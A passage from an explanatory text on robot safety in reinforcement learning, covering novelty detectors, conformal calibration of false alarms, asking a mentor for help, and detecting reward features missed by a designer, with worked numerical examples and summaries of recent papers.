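where K is the number of models and f̄ is their average prediction. Suppose two models learn to predict how rough the ground is, and on the design maps the roughness equals the sensor reading. One model may end up relying on the first sensor and the other on the second. They both predict 2 for the reading (2, 2), but for (2, −2) they predict 2 and −2, a spread of 2. Offline reinforcement learning uses the same spread as a penalty on the reward.

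Random network distillation uses a network with fixed random weights. A second network is trained to copy its output on familiar states, and the score is the copy's squared error. For example, suppose the fixed network computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ from two sensor readings. The sensors agree on every design map, so the output there equals their shared reading, and a copy trained from zero weights learns ½x₁ + ½x₂, which matches it exactly. For (2, −2), the fixed network gives 10 and the copy gives 0, so the score is 100. Because the fixed network is deterministic, unpredictability in the world does not by itself increase the error.

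Reconstruction error is the squared difference between a state and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a model that compresses the state into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. If a state has two readings, an autoencoder that keeps only their average rebuilds (2, 2) perfectly but turns (2, −2) into (0, 0), an error of 8.

| Reading | Mahalanobis distance | Ensemble disagreement | Distillation error | Reconstruction error |
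|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 8.9 | 2 | 100 | 8 |
| (20, 20) | 19.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four scores flag the disagreement, but only the Mahalanobis distance flags (20, 20). The other three rely on models making errors outside their training data, and these simple models extrapolate the straight line correctly. Neural networks are less regular and would probably make some error at (20, 20), but nobody controls how large. If both sensors gave lava an ordinary dirt reading, none of these scores would distinguish it from dirt.

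A score can also be based on transitions. A model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the score is its prediction error. This can reveal a change in the dynamics that leaves each individual state looking normal, such as wheels that turn less than the robot commands. However, the error is available only after the step, so it cannot prevent that step.

### How well detectors work

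In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, three walking or running robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten agents per environment, froze them, and introduced a fault one third of the way through an episode. The main comparison covers noisy sensors, sensors that drop out, an abrupt shift in the readings, and an actuator that sticks. Before running any detector, they set the severity of each fault by its measured effect on the trajectory.

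Their main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a step after the fault scores higher than a fault-free step, where 0.5 is chance. They take the fault-free step from the same point in a twin run, because otherwise a detector can look good just because its score drifts upward during an episode. When the researchers compared late steps with early ones in runs without a fault, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find one.

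| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when it flags 95% of faulty steps | Delay before the first alarm (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Next-state prediction error | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

ACTI, the new detector, fits one model that predicts the next state and another that predicts the previous one. It compares the probabilities the two models assign to the observed step, measures how far this comparison is from normal for that point in the episode, and averages over the last 20 steps. The backward model added nothing measurable. A version with only the forward model had a similar AUROC and raised its alarm about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend using that one. Averaging helped much more.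 At a middle level of severity, it raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but delayed the alarm by about four steps.

Eleven steps is a long time for Alice's robot to drive on lava. To keep it out of lava, she needs a score that works on cells ahead of it, such as the Mahalanobis distance, and scores of this kind did worse in this test. Their results also varied widely. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.645 on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm, and 0.959 on the humanoid robot. But the four faults did not include new terrain, so the ranking might differ for a hazard that looks unusual from the start.

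The gap between familiar and unfamiliar states can be very wide when the change is visible. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector, then tested it with new objects around the socket and rearranged cables. It measured Mahalanobis distance inside a neural network trained to predict safety violations. The distance averaged about 1.2 in familiar runs and was above 8.5 in the changed ones. These figures are meaningful only relative to each other, because the typical distance depends on the number of features. If d features follow a bell curve, a familiar state lies about √d from the average, so 8.5 would be extreme with two features but ordinary with a hundred.

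Shithil and Liu used the distance to check the size of the shift. Their alarm used two other numbers from the same network, a predicted risk of violation and an estimate of how little evidence supports that prediction. If either passed its threshold, a backup policy took over and steered the arm to a safer position. They had trained the backup on recordings of people guiding the arm out of near-failures, including 200 recordings for the USB task.

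With an alarm based on risk alone, the arm averaged 32 unsafe events per three-hour training session, and the final policy succeeded in 66% of attempts. Adding the evidence estimate cut unsafe events to 15 and raised success to 83%. These are averages over three sessions. Across the study's three tasks, the combined alarm led to 31% fewer unsafe events than one based on lack of evidence alone. But in the changed USB setting, the combined alarm flagged only 57% of the unsafe runs, versus 82% in the familiar setting.

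### False alarms over a long episode

A threshold that seems strict for one step may be useless over a whole episode. If 1% of familiar steps exceed it, the robot raises an average of ten false alarms in a 1,000-step episode. If the steps are also independent, the chance of having no false alarms is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Most detectors in Mittag and colleagues' comparison used a threshold that about 5% of clean steps exceeded, which gives about 50 alarmed steps in an episode of that length.

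Neighbouring steps usually resemble each other, so in practice false alarms come in clusters and more episodes have none than this calculation suggests, but the size of the problem is similar. If steps were independent, keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% per episode would require a rate of about 0.001% per step, and Alice would need well over 100,000 familiar steps to estimate that rate.

She can avoid this estimate by calibrating on whole episodes. She records only the highest score from each held-back familiar episode, then sets the threshold so that 1% of these maxima exceed it. About 1% of familiar episodes will then trigger a false alarm, however long they are and however closely their steps are related.

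Conformal calibration makes this exact. Alice sorts the maxima from n familiar episodes and, for a target false-alarm rate α, uses the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 episodes and α = 5%, she uses the 95th. If a new episode comes from the same source as the old ones, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing above the 95th. The argument doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve or that the detector is any good.

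Guaranteeing a 1% rate takes at least 99 episodes, because with fewer the formula gives a position past the end of the list. Mittag and colleagues set aside 20 episodes to calibrate each agent's detectors, and the lowest rate that 20 episodes can guarantee is 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

The guarantee only covers false alarms on familiar episodes. A detector that gave every state a random score would satisfy it but be useless for finding lava. The guarantee also requires new episodes to come from the same source as the calibration episodes. If Alice calibrates with one policy and then lets the robot keep optimizing, the robot visits different states and the guarantee no longer holds. Recalibrating on the new policy's episodes would restore the false-alarm rate, but any bad states the robot has started to visit would then count as familiar.

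When hazards are rare, most alarms can be false even with a good threshold. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 episodes contain a hazard, and the detector catches 95% of these while raising false alarms in 1% of the rest. Alice gets 95 real alarms and 999 false ones. If she starts dismissing alarms without checking them after the first few dozen, the detector no longer protects her.

### Novelty and unreliable rewards

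A high novelty score means that a state differs from the recorded ones, but the designed reward may still be right there. If someone repaints a wall along the robot's route, the new colour may set off the alarm, although Alice's scores for dirt, grass and target are as good as before. She could drop colour from the representation, but that assumes colour will never matter, and it may be the easiest way to recognise lava.

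Mistaking an unfamiliar state for a familiar one is more dangerous than the reverse. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, a detector that measured size on an ordinary scale would still treat the second spot as familiar. A better representation would place the two far apart, but someone would have to know about the jump to build it.

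A reward can become unreliable even when no state changes. When Mittag and colleagues altered only the rewards in their recorded runs, the scores of their transition-based detectors stayed the same, because none of them uses the reward as input. In a comparison where a detector did use it, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change became larger. The receptionist who presses the delivery button at every visit is an example of this problem. A detector that monitored the robot's rewards might flag the suspiciously high rate of successful deliveries, while one that monitored the corridor would not.

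Some researchers build the novelty check into the reward. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward model on 30 expert demonstrations per task. The model divides a task into K stages, estimates the current stage k (counting from 0) and the progress p within it, and gives a reward of (k + p)/K until the task succeeds. With four stages, a robot arm 60% of the way through the third receives 0.65.

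The model checks its inputs in three ways. It has two estimates of progress, one from a neural network and one copied from the most similar moment in the expert videos. As the Mahalanobis distance d of the current image grows, the weight on the network's estimate shrinks according to

g = 1/(1 + e^(κd)),

where κ sets how quickly this happens. Beyond a cutoff distance, progress counts as zero. Separately, if an autoencoder reconstructs recent images poorly, the model resets the stage to the first one. In the example, passing the cutoff lowers the reward from 0.65 to 0.5, and resetting the stage as well lowers it to 0. The third check, a small network that looks for a stable grasp, blocks the reward for later stages until the arm is holding the object.

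With this formula, the network's estimate never gets more than half the weight, since g is ½ when d = 0. This may not matter much, because the video-based estimate should be accurate for images close to the expert's.

Zero is a safe default here because every other reward is positive. In Alice's reward, however, a step on dirt scores −1, so scoring unfamiliar cells 0 would make them more attractive than dirt. Her original lava weight had this effect. A fallback reward protects the agent only if it is lower than what the agent can earn in familiar states.

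Yang and colleagues tested the full method on 14 simulated tasks, and it beat two other ways of learning rewards from images on all of them. They did not test the method with only the novelty checks removed, so it is unclear how much those checks contributed. When they removed the grasp check in two tasks, the reward moved on to the next stage before the arm had hold of the object, and the arm often continued to the target with an empty gripper. The gripper takes up only a small part of the image, so an arm with an empty gripper can look much like one carrying the object. The grasp check prevented this error by testing a specific fact the reward relied on, that the arm was holding the object.

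### What to do after an alarm

An alarm does not show which part of the situation changed. Wibowo and colleagues describe it as an open problem to tell from an agent's data whether the states, sensors, dynamics or rewards have shifted. The response therefore has to suit several possible causes. Stopping is reasonable for a robot on a lawn but dangerous for a car on a motorway, and the situation may be unfamiliar to a backup policy too. Asking a person avoids both problems if the person can answer in time.

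In theory, an agent sometimes needs this kind of help. In the setting that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them. If it tries one, it risks low reward forever, and if it tries neither, it misses the high reward. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show that, even when an agent can ask a mentor what to do, any algorithm in general either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can also learn it when mistakes are harmful, and its rate of asking falls towards zero over time.

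The 2025 paper extends this to earning reward in environments with irreversible mistakes. Its algorithm keeps a list of the states in which it asked for help, along with the mentor's answers. In a new state, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, say driving north. The agent then finds the nearest listed state in which the mentor also chose to drive north. If that state is farther than a set distance ε, the agent asks the mentor and takes the action the mentor chooses. Otherwise it drives north.

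Familiarity here depends on the proposed action. Even if Alice said "turn back" in many neighboring cells, a cell is still unfamiliar when the agent proposes driving on, so the agent asks.

The guarantee rests on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in state s with action a, and let π(s) be the mentor's choice there. The assumption is that, for any two states s and s′,

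|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′),

where L is a constant. In other words, using advice from a nearby state costs little safety. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need a reliable measure of distance, and the X-ray example is a case where the obvious measure fails. Without the assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for an easily learned mentor policy.

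In this setting, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The agent can only be expected to match the mentor, including the mentor's mistakes. The upper limit on the share of steps also falls slowly when a state has many features. Ignoring constants, it shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n the number of features. Over a million steps, this is 10% with two features and 53% with ten. Getting down to 1% with ten features would take about 10⁴⁴ steps. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might ask far less, but they guarantee little for a robot with a camera, whose states have many features.

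Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested 23 ways of deciding when to ask an expert for help in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. A novice program trained on one set of tasks faced different or harder ones. It could hand control to the expert at any step and take it back later. Each step the expert took carried a penalty, and the researchers averaged performance over a range of penalties, up to the average reward for one action.

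No method came first in more than three environments. Handing over at random, with a well-chosen probability, did surprisingly well. Scores based on the novice's confidence in its own action, such as the gap between its two most probable choices, clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Deep SVDD is a novelty detector that trains a network to map familiar states into a small sphere and scores a new state by its distance from the centre. The study tested no other novelty detectors, so the result may not hold for them.

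Choosing a threshold was harder than usual because the novice had no access to the expert before the test. Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation with a weaker novice, trained on fewer tasks, and used the original novice as the expert. They picked the threshold that worked best for this pair, and it usually did almost as well as one chosen with the real expert and test tasks. They left out environments where they could not make the weaker novice perform about as badly as the real one would, which probably makes the procedure look better than it is.

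In 10 environments, a handover policy trained directly on the test tasks did substantially better than any of the practical methods. Danesh and colleagues conclude that comparing one score to one threshold is too simple a way to decide when to hand over. Their experts were programs that always answered immediately, so the study does not cover people who are slow, tired or distracted.

The success of confidence scores also doesn't carry over to cases where the reward is in doubt. The scores measure how strongly the novice favors one action over the others, and the reward in this benchmark was correct. A robot whose sensor labels lava as the target would head for it with high confidence, so it would pass a confidence check at the edge of the lava. A novelty detector on the raw sensor readings would at least have a chance of stopping it.

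## Detecting features the reward does not account for

A robot can do harm in a state that no novelty detector would flag. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that may push a box over a rug and dirty it because the model it plans with leaves out the rug. The rug may have been in the room on every test run, so the state is familiar, but the features the reward can score don't include a clean rug. Conversely, a repainted wall makes the state unfamiliar, but the reward is still right.

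The two problems need different remedies. More maps with lava would help Alice if her reward has a lava weight that she never tested, but more rooms with rugs would not help the box-pushing robot, because no setting of its weights expresses a preference about rugs. Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights doesn't help the box-pushing robot either, for the same reason it didn't help the Lavaland robot that saw only colours.

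### Correlations that break

A reward can omit a feature that matters and still work because another feature is correlated with it. Suppose a robot arm carries coffee past a person at a table, who wants the cup kept away from her laptop and her body. During design, the laptop sits in front of her, so routes that avoid one usually avoid the other, and the designer scores only the distance from the laptop. The robot also records the distance from the person, but the reward doesn't use it. If someone then moves the laptop to the far end of the table, a route that avoids the laptop may pass too close to her.

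The table below gives made-up route averages for each distance, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the design routes. The covariance is then the average product of the two distances, which is positive when they tend to be high or low together.

| | Design routes | Deployment routes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of distance from laptop | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of distance from person | 1 | 1 |
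| Covariance of the two | 0.6 | 0 |
| Variance of their difference | 0.8 | 2 |

Monitoring either distance alone would show no change, but the variance of their difference changes because it equals 1 + 1 − 2 × covariance. A simple test adds up the squared differences over a batch of 50 routes. If the distances follow bell curves and the routes are independent, the sum averages 40 under the design conditions and exceeds 69 in one batch in a thousand. After the laptop moves, the sum averages 100, and about 95% of batches exceed 69.

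Checking one route at a time is much less effective here. At the same false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, a check on the difference would catch only about 4% of the deployment routes, because most single routes still look ordinary when the correlation weakens. However, the batch test raises an alarm only after the robot has completed 50 routes. The distance-based detectors in the previous section can catch such a change on the first route only if the two features agreed almost perfectly during design, as the two terrain sensors did.

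The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of pairs tested. A robot that records 20 features has 190 pairs to test. If the tests are independent and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 17%. The designer can reduce this by testing only pairs in which the reward scores one feature and ignores the other. If the reward scores four of the 20 features, there are 64 such pairs and the chance falls to about 6%.

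An alarm shows that one feature no longer stands in for another, but the designer still has to decide whether the ignored feature matters. For example, the distance from the person may also have been correlated with the distance from a lamp that nobody cares about. The test can compare only features that the robot records.

### Corrections that no available reward explains

People often notice that a robot is doing something wrong before any statistic shows it, and they may push the robot to correct it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup. The arm's reward is a weighted sum of features such as the cup's distance from the table. In an earlier method, the robot treated each push as evidence about the weights and changed each weight in proportion to how much the push changed its feature. If someone pushes the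 arm away from her body and it dips slightly, a robot with no feature for distance from her body updates its weights as if she wanted the cup closer to the table.

Their remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change the robot measured. Let u be the push, a list of forces on the robot's joints, and let ‖u‖², the sum of their squares, represent the person's effort. The robot computes the feature totals the push produces and then finds u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same totals. The difference ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² is the effort the robot's features cannot explain.

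The model assumes that people choose pushes noisily, with a probability proportional to

β^(k/2) × exp(−β(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of joints and β measures how consistently people avoid wasted effort. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the value that best fits a single push:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Suppose that a push has only a sideways and a downward component, and that only the downward one changes the cup's distance from the table. A push of 3 sideways and 1 down has a squared effort of 10, but a push of 1 straight down would have changed the distance as much with an effort of 1, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 9) = 0.11. A push of 0.3 sideways and 3 down has an effort of 9.09 against a minimum of 9, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 0.09) = 11. The two pushes are about equally hard, but only the second makes sense as a request to lower the cup.

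Inverse Reward Design uses a similar β for the designer's skill but fixes it in advance. Estimating β for each push makes it measure how well the available features explain the person's behavior.

The size of β̂ means little until someone has calibrated it. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup, once per run, to correct the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person. They then computed β̂ as if the robot had only some of these features, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to 0 when it didn't. The unexplained pushes still noticeably changed the features the robot did have, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned from them.

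From these recordings, the researchers estimated how likely each value of β̂ is for the two kinds of push. If a value is four times as likely for explained pushes as for the other kind, and both kinds are equally likely beforehand, there is an 80% chance that the new push is an explained one. The robot makes nearly its full weight update when this chance is close to 1 and almost none when it is close to 0.

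In a test of the method, 12 participants each corrected the robot in four tasks, two in which it had the relevant feature and two in which it did not. When it lacked the feature, the robot that estimated β̂ ended up significantly closer to the desired route than one that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two did about equally well. Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the new method, but their ratings of whether the robot understood or completed the task did not differ significantly. This fits the method's design, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it the missing feature. Participants were also told which feature to correct and saw the desired route beforehand, so their pushes were probably clearer than those of someone reacting to a surprise.

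*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to complete demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot's features are efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. It pairs 19 combinations of feature weights with nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and works out which pairs best explain the movement.

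Twelve people demonstrated each of four cases. When they avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, all the weights were about equally likely and β was correctly low.

The other two cases went less well. From a different starting position, some people who were avoiding their own bodies also happened to stay away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. This is the correlation problem again. The fit did not reveal the error because the wrong feature explained the behaviour well. Only the demonstrations that ignored the laptop and took a short path produced a low β.

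In the last case, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot already had a feature for this. The robot's formula adds up the distance from the table over the whole route, so the best route by that formula drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration did not clearly point to the table feature, although all 12 together did. A low fit can therefore mean that a feature is missing or that the formula for an existing feature doesn't match how people think about it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose their movements.

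Missing features are harder to detect when the reward is richer. A robot with three features can explain little behaviour, so it soon meets some that doesn't fit. A reward with hundreds of features, or one built from a neural network, can explain almost any single push. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem and think the robot would need many varied inputs, until no single reward could explain them all. The method is therefore most useful for simple hand-written rewards, which are also the most likely to lack a feature.

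### Free, locked and unknown features

A weight of 0 in a weighted sum can mean that Alice is indifferent to a feature or that she never thought about it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, distinguish these cases by labeling each feature free, locked or unknown. The agent knows it may change free features, such as its own position, and must not change locked ones, such as an expensive vase. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

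This requires a factored problem, in which a state is a list of separate features, such as the position of each box, whether each door is open and whether each carpet is clean. The agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that never visit a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. In the box-pushing example, the rug's cleanliness would start as unknown, so the robot would go around the rug.

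An agent this cautious may be slow, or may find no permitted way to do the task, so Zhang and colleagues let it ask questions. In their example, an agent has to turn off a switch in another part of a building. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. Two slower routes each require moving a box and opening a door, and a fourth requires opening the same door and walking around the boxes. A third box and another closed door are not on any of these routes.

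The agent first plans as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature, and finds that it would dirty the carpet. It then plans again as if the carpet had to stay clean, and this plan changes the first box and the door. If the first box has to stay as it is too, the plan changes the second box. Once no new combination of restrictions adds a feature, the agent has found everything worth asking about. It never asks about the third box or the other door, because it wouldn't change them whatever the user said.

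If the user will answer only a few questions, the agent uses minimax regret to choose which ones to ask. Suppose it can ask about one feature, and the trip takes 4 steps over the carpet, 7 through the door and 12 by a route that is already permitted.

| Question | Worst case | Steps taken | Steps with the other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Only the door is free | 12 | 7 | 5 |
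| Door | Only the carpet is free | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The agent asks about the carpet, because the most it can lose by asking the wrong question is smaller.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated 6-by-6 grids with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a question set as good as the one from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over a faster greedy method was largest when the agent could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. Simpler methods did nearly as well when there were few relevant features or enough questions to cover most of them. A follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), covers agents that start with no permitted policy. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe policy or proving that none exists.

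Unlike the other two signals, the bookkeeping guarantees that the agent never changes an unknown feature without permission. But the guarantee covers only features on the list, so it doesn't protect a rug whose cleanliness isn't part of the state. It also assumes that the agent can predict exactly what its actions will change. Three labels also can't capture every preference. For example, someone may not mind the robot opening a door as long as it closes the door afterwards. Zhang and colleagues discuss adding such conditions, but the number of cases the agent has to plan for then grows quickly.

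### Teaching the missing feature

Once a poor fit shows that the reward is missing a feature, the robot has to learn that feature. It can ask for demonstrations of the whole task and train a neural network to infer a reward from them. But a demonstration mixes together everything the person cares about, and many rewards can explain the same few movements. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) instead ask for a more specific kind of input called a feature trace. To teach the robot about laptops, a person places its arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this several times, in different directions and from different heights.

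Each trace gives an order. Any state on it should have a higher feature value than every later one, and the robot trains a small neural network φ to respect that order. For two states s and s′, the model sets the probability that s has the higher value at

e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

The training also pushes all the starting points toward one common value and all the end points toward another. A few traces provide a lot of training data. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 comparisons between starting points and between end points. The traces and the network don't determine how much the feature matters. To learn that, the robot adds the feature to its reward with a weight of 0, then updates the weight using the earlier push that it couldn't explain.

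The researchers tested this on a robot arm in three tasks, each with one feature removed from the reward. They compared it with a neural network trained on demonstrations, which was given the remaining features and more recorded states. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, across 10,000 random arm positions, many far from anything the person had shown.

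Twelve other people, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces each. Their features were somewhat worse than the researchers', but much closer to those than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on these features still beat rewards learned from expert demonstrations, although the experts supplied the pushes that set the weights. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to teaching every feature one at a time before the robot learns any reward.

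Bobu and colleagues told the participants which feature to teach, so the study did not test the harder problem of identifying the missing feature. Someone who pushes a robot away may not be able to name what bothered her. Bobu and colleagues also note that people may not know how to demonstrate an abstract feature such as comfort.

The robot's inputs were the positions of its joints and nearby objects, and the orientation of its hand. Training on positions and orientations at the same time was surprisingly difficult because the network picked up accidental correlations between them. The reported results therefore use only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. That choice gave the learner a hint about which inputs mattered, and a robot meeting an unknown feature wouldn't have that hint.

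Teaching cannot make up for a missing sensor. If a robot's sensors return the same readings for a cup of boiling water and a cup of cold water, any reward computed from those readings scores both cups the same. A person would correct the robot for carrying the hot cup over a child but not the cold one, and the robot would receive inconsistent responses to what looks like the same situation. The reward's poor fit to these corrections might suggest that something is wrong, but it would look much like noise. Someone who knows that temperature matters has to decide to add a thermometer.

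### Mapping a new object to a familiar one

When a robot meets an object that was not in its training, it can sometimes treat the object as a familiar one instead of needing a new feature, but choosing which familiar one is difficult. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to pack a paintbrush for an art class. At the next class, the robot finds molding clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The scrubber looks the most like a paintbrush and the toothbrush has the most similar name, but the person wants the clay.

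GIFT bases the choice on what the person was trying to do. The researchers first give a language model, GPT-4o, descriptions of the person's demonstrations alongside routes that the person did not prefer in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. The model writes a short statement of the intent that explains the difference, for instance "pack art supplies". In a new scene, the language model judges whether each object is relevant to that intent. The system replaces a relevant object with the training object that played the same role, and labels an irrelevant one as a distractor. The robot's own position stays as it is. If f is this translation and R the reward learned in training, the score of a new route ξ is

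R(f(ξ)),

so the reward never has to score an object it wasn't trained on. The same paintbrush can lead to different translations. Under the intent "set aside painting supplies", the clay becomes a distractor.

Amin and colleagues tested this in four simulated tasks, drawing separate training and test objects from a pool of more than 50. In each scene, they took 250 pairs of routes and counted how often the translated reward gave the higher score to the route the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by about 7% in the two simpler tasks, carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill, and by about 20% in the two harder ones, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking the same language model without telling it the intent.

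Matching by appearance or wording failed even when the researchers set the similarity threshold using the correct answers. In the drawer task, these measures rated a paper ring as similar to a diamond ring. Without the intent, the language model dismissed many relevant objects as distractors. This comparison is the best evidence that the intent matters, because nothing else changed. In versions of the two harder tasks on a real robot arm, GIFT gave the highest scores to packing the clay and storing an iPhone.

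The tests favoured the method in some ways. The researchers wrote the true intents themselves, and each fits in a few words. They also supplied descriptions of the objects, which a deployed robot would have to get from its cameras. They note that the language model sometimes states an intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that the system doesn't estimate its own confidence or decline to answer.

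Even with the correct intent, GIFT can match a new object to a familiar one that carries different risks. An open jar of paint is an art supply, so GIFT would presumably score it as a paintbrush, but a reward learned from paintbrushes is unlikely to favor keeping the jar upright or away from the sketchbook. GIFT also judges relevance as yes or no, so in the mug task a cheap radio that counts as sensitive to water would get the same protection as the laptop it replaces.

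Objects labelled as distractors may pose the larger risk. A puddle of acid between the robot and the backpack has nothing to do with packing art supplies, so the robot would treat it like any other irrelevant object. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the robot could not change anything whose status was unknown. GIFT has no "unknown" status, so an object that matters for a reason the demonstrations never showed gets the same label as one that doesn't matter.

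## Separating uncertainty about the reward from uncertainty about the environment

Corrections, answers and demonstrations all come from a person. A robot can collect far more data on its own by driving around and recording what happens, but almost all of that data is about how the environment responds to the robot's actions.

Suppose Alice's robot enters lava for the first time and the designed reward returns 0. Reinforcement learning usually treats this 0 as feedback, but the robot has the formula and could have computed it before setting off. The formula returns 0 on lava whether Alice's true weight is 0 or −50, so the observation has probability 1 under both hypotheses and Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged, however many steps the robot takes on lava. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) calls the observability of reward "a convenient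 fiction", except in settings with simple, objective measures of performance.

A robot can learn about its environment by watching transitions. If it thinks its wheels are equally likely to slip on 10% or on 50% of muddy steps, a single slip raises the probability of the slippery case to 83%. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) builds this kind of learning into a planner. In its example, a delivery rover moves to a place with different friction and visibility, and keeps a joint belief about its current state and which shift has occurred. After each observation, the rover reweights every combination of state and shift by how well it predicted that observation. The reward function plays no part in this update, because the planner treats it as known and uses it only to compare plans. If we added Alice's possible opinions of lava to the belief,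 each update would multiply them all by the same factor, so their relative probabilities would not change.

The delivery robot whose reward depends on a receptionist's button is a partial exception. It can't compute its score in advance, so it learns something from the score, but only about when the receptionist presses the button.

A robot can still learn about a person's wishes by learning about the environment, if what it learns changes how it interprets something the person did. Suppose Alice drives around a patch of mud. She might dislike muddy wheels, or she might know that the mud is slippery. If each independently has a 50% chance of being true beforehand, and she detours when at least one is true, then her detour raises the chance that she dislikes muddy wheels to two in three. If the robot then test-drives the patch and finds that it isn't slippery, it can be certain that she does.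 The test drive provides information about her wishes only because it helps explain her detour.

### Splitting the variance

Let G be a route's expected return for a given reward function and given dynamics, with chance events such as individual slips averaged out. The robot is uncertain about both the reward and the dynamics, so it has a range of values for G. The law of total variance splits that range into two parts:

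Var(G) = Var(E[G | reward]) + E[Var(G | reward)].

To find the reward's part of the variance in G, we average G over the dynamics for each candidate reward, then take the variance of those averages. The other part is the variance that would remain, on average, if the robot knew the reward.

Suppose Alice either doesn't mind lava or minds it a lot, the ground is either dry or wet, and all four combinations are equally likely. Route 1 crosses lava and takes four more steps when the ground is wet. Route 2 climbs a muddy slope far from any lava, and the robot gets stuck there if the ground is wet. Route 3 runs along the edge of the lava, and the robot slides in if the ground is wet.

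| Route | Dry, doesn't mind | Dry, minds | Wet, doesn't mind | Wet, minds | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −30 | 6 | −34 | 404 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | −30 | −30 | 400 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −30 | 300 |

For Route 1, the average return is 8 if Alice doesn't mind lava and −32 if she does, and the variance of these two averages is 400. Once the reward is fixed, the two possible returns differ by 4, so their variance is 4. For Route 2, the whole variance of 400 comes from the dynamics.

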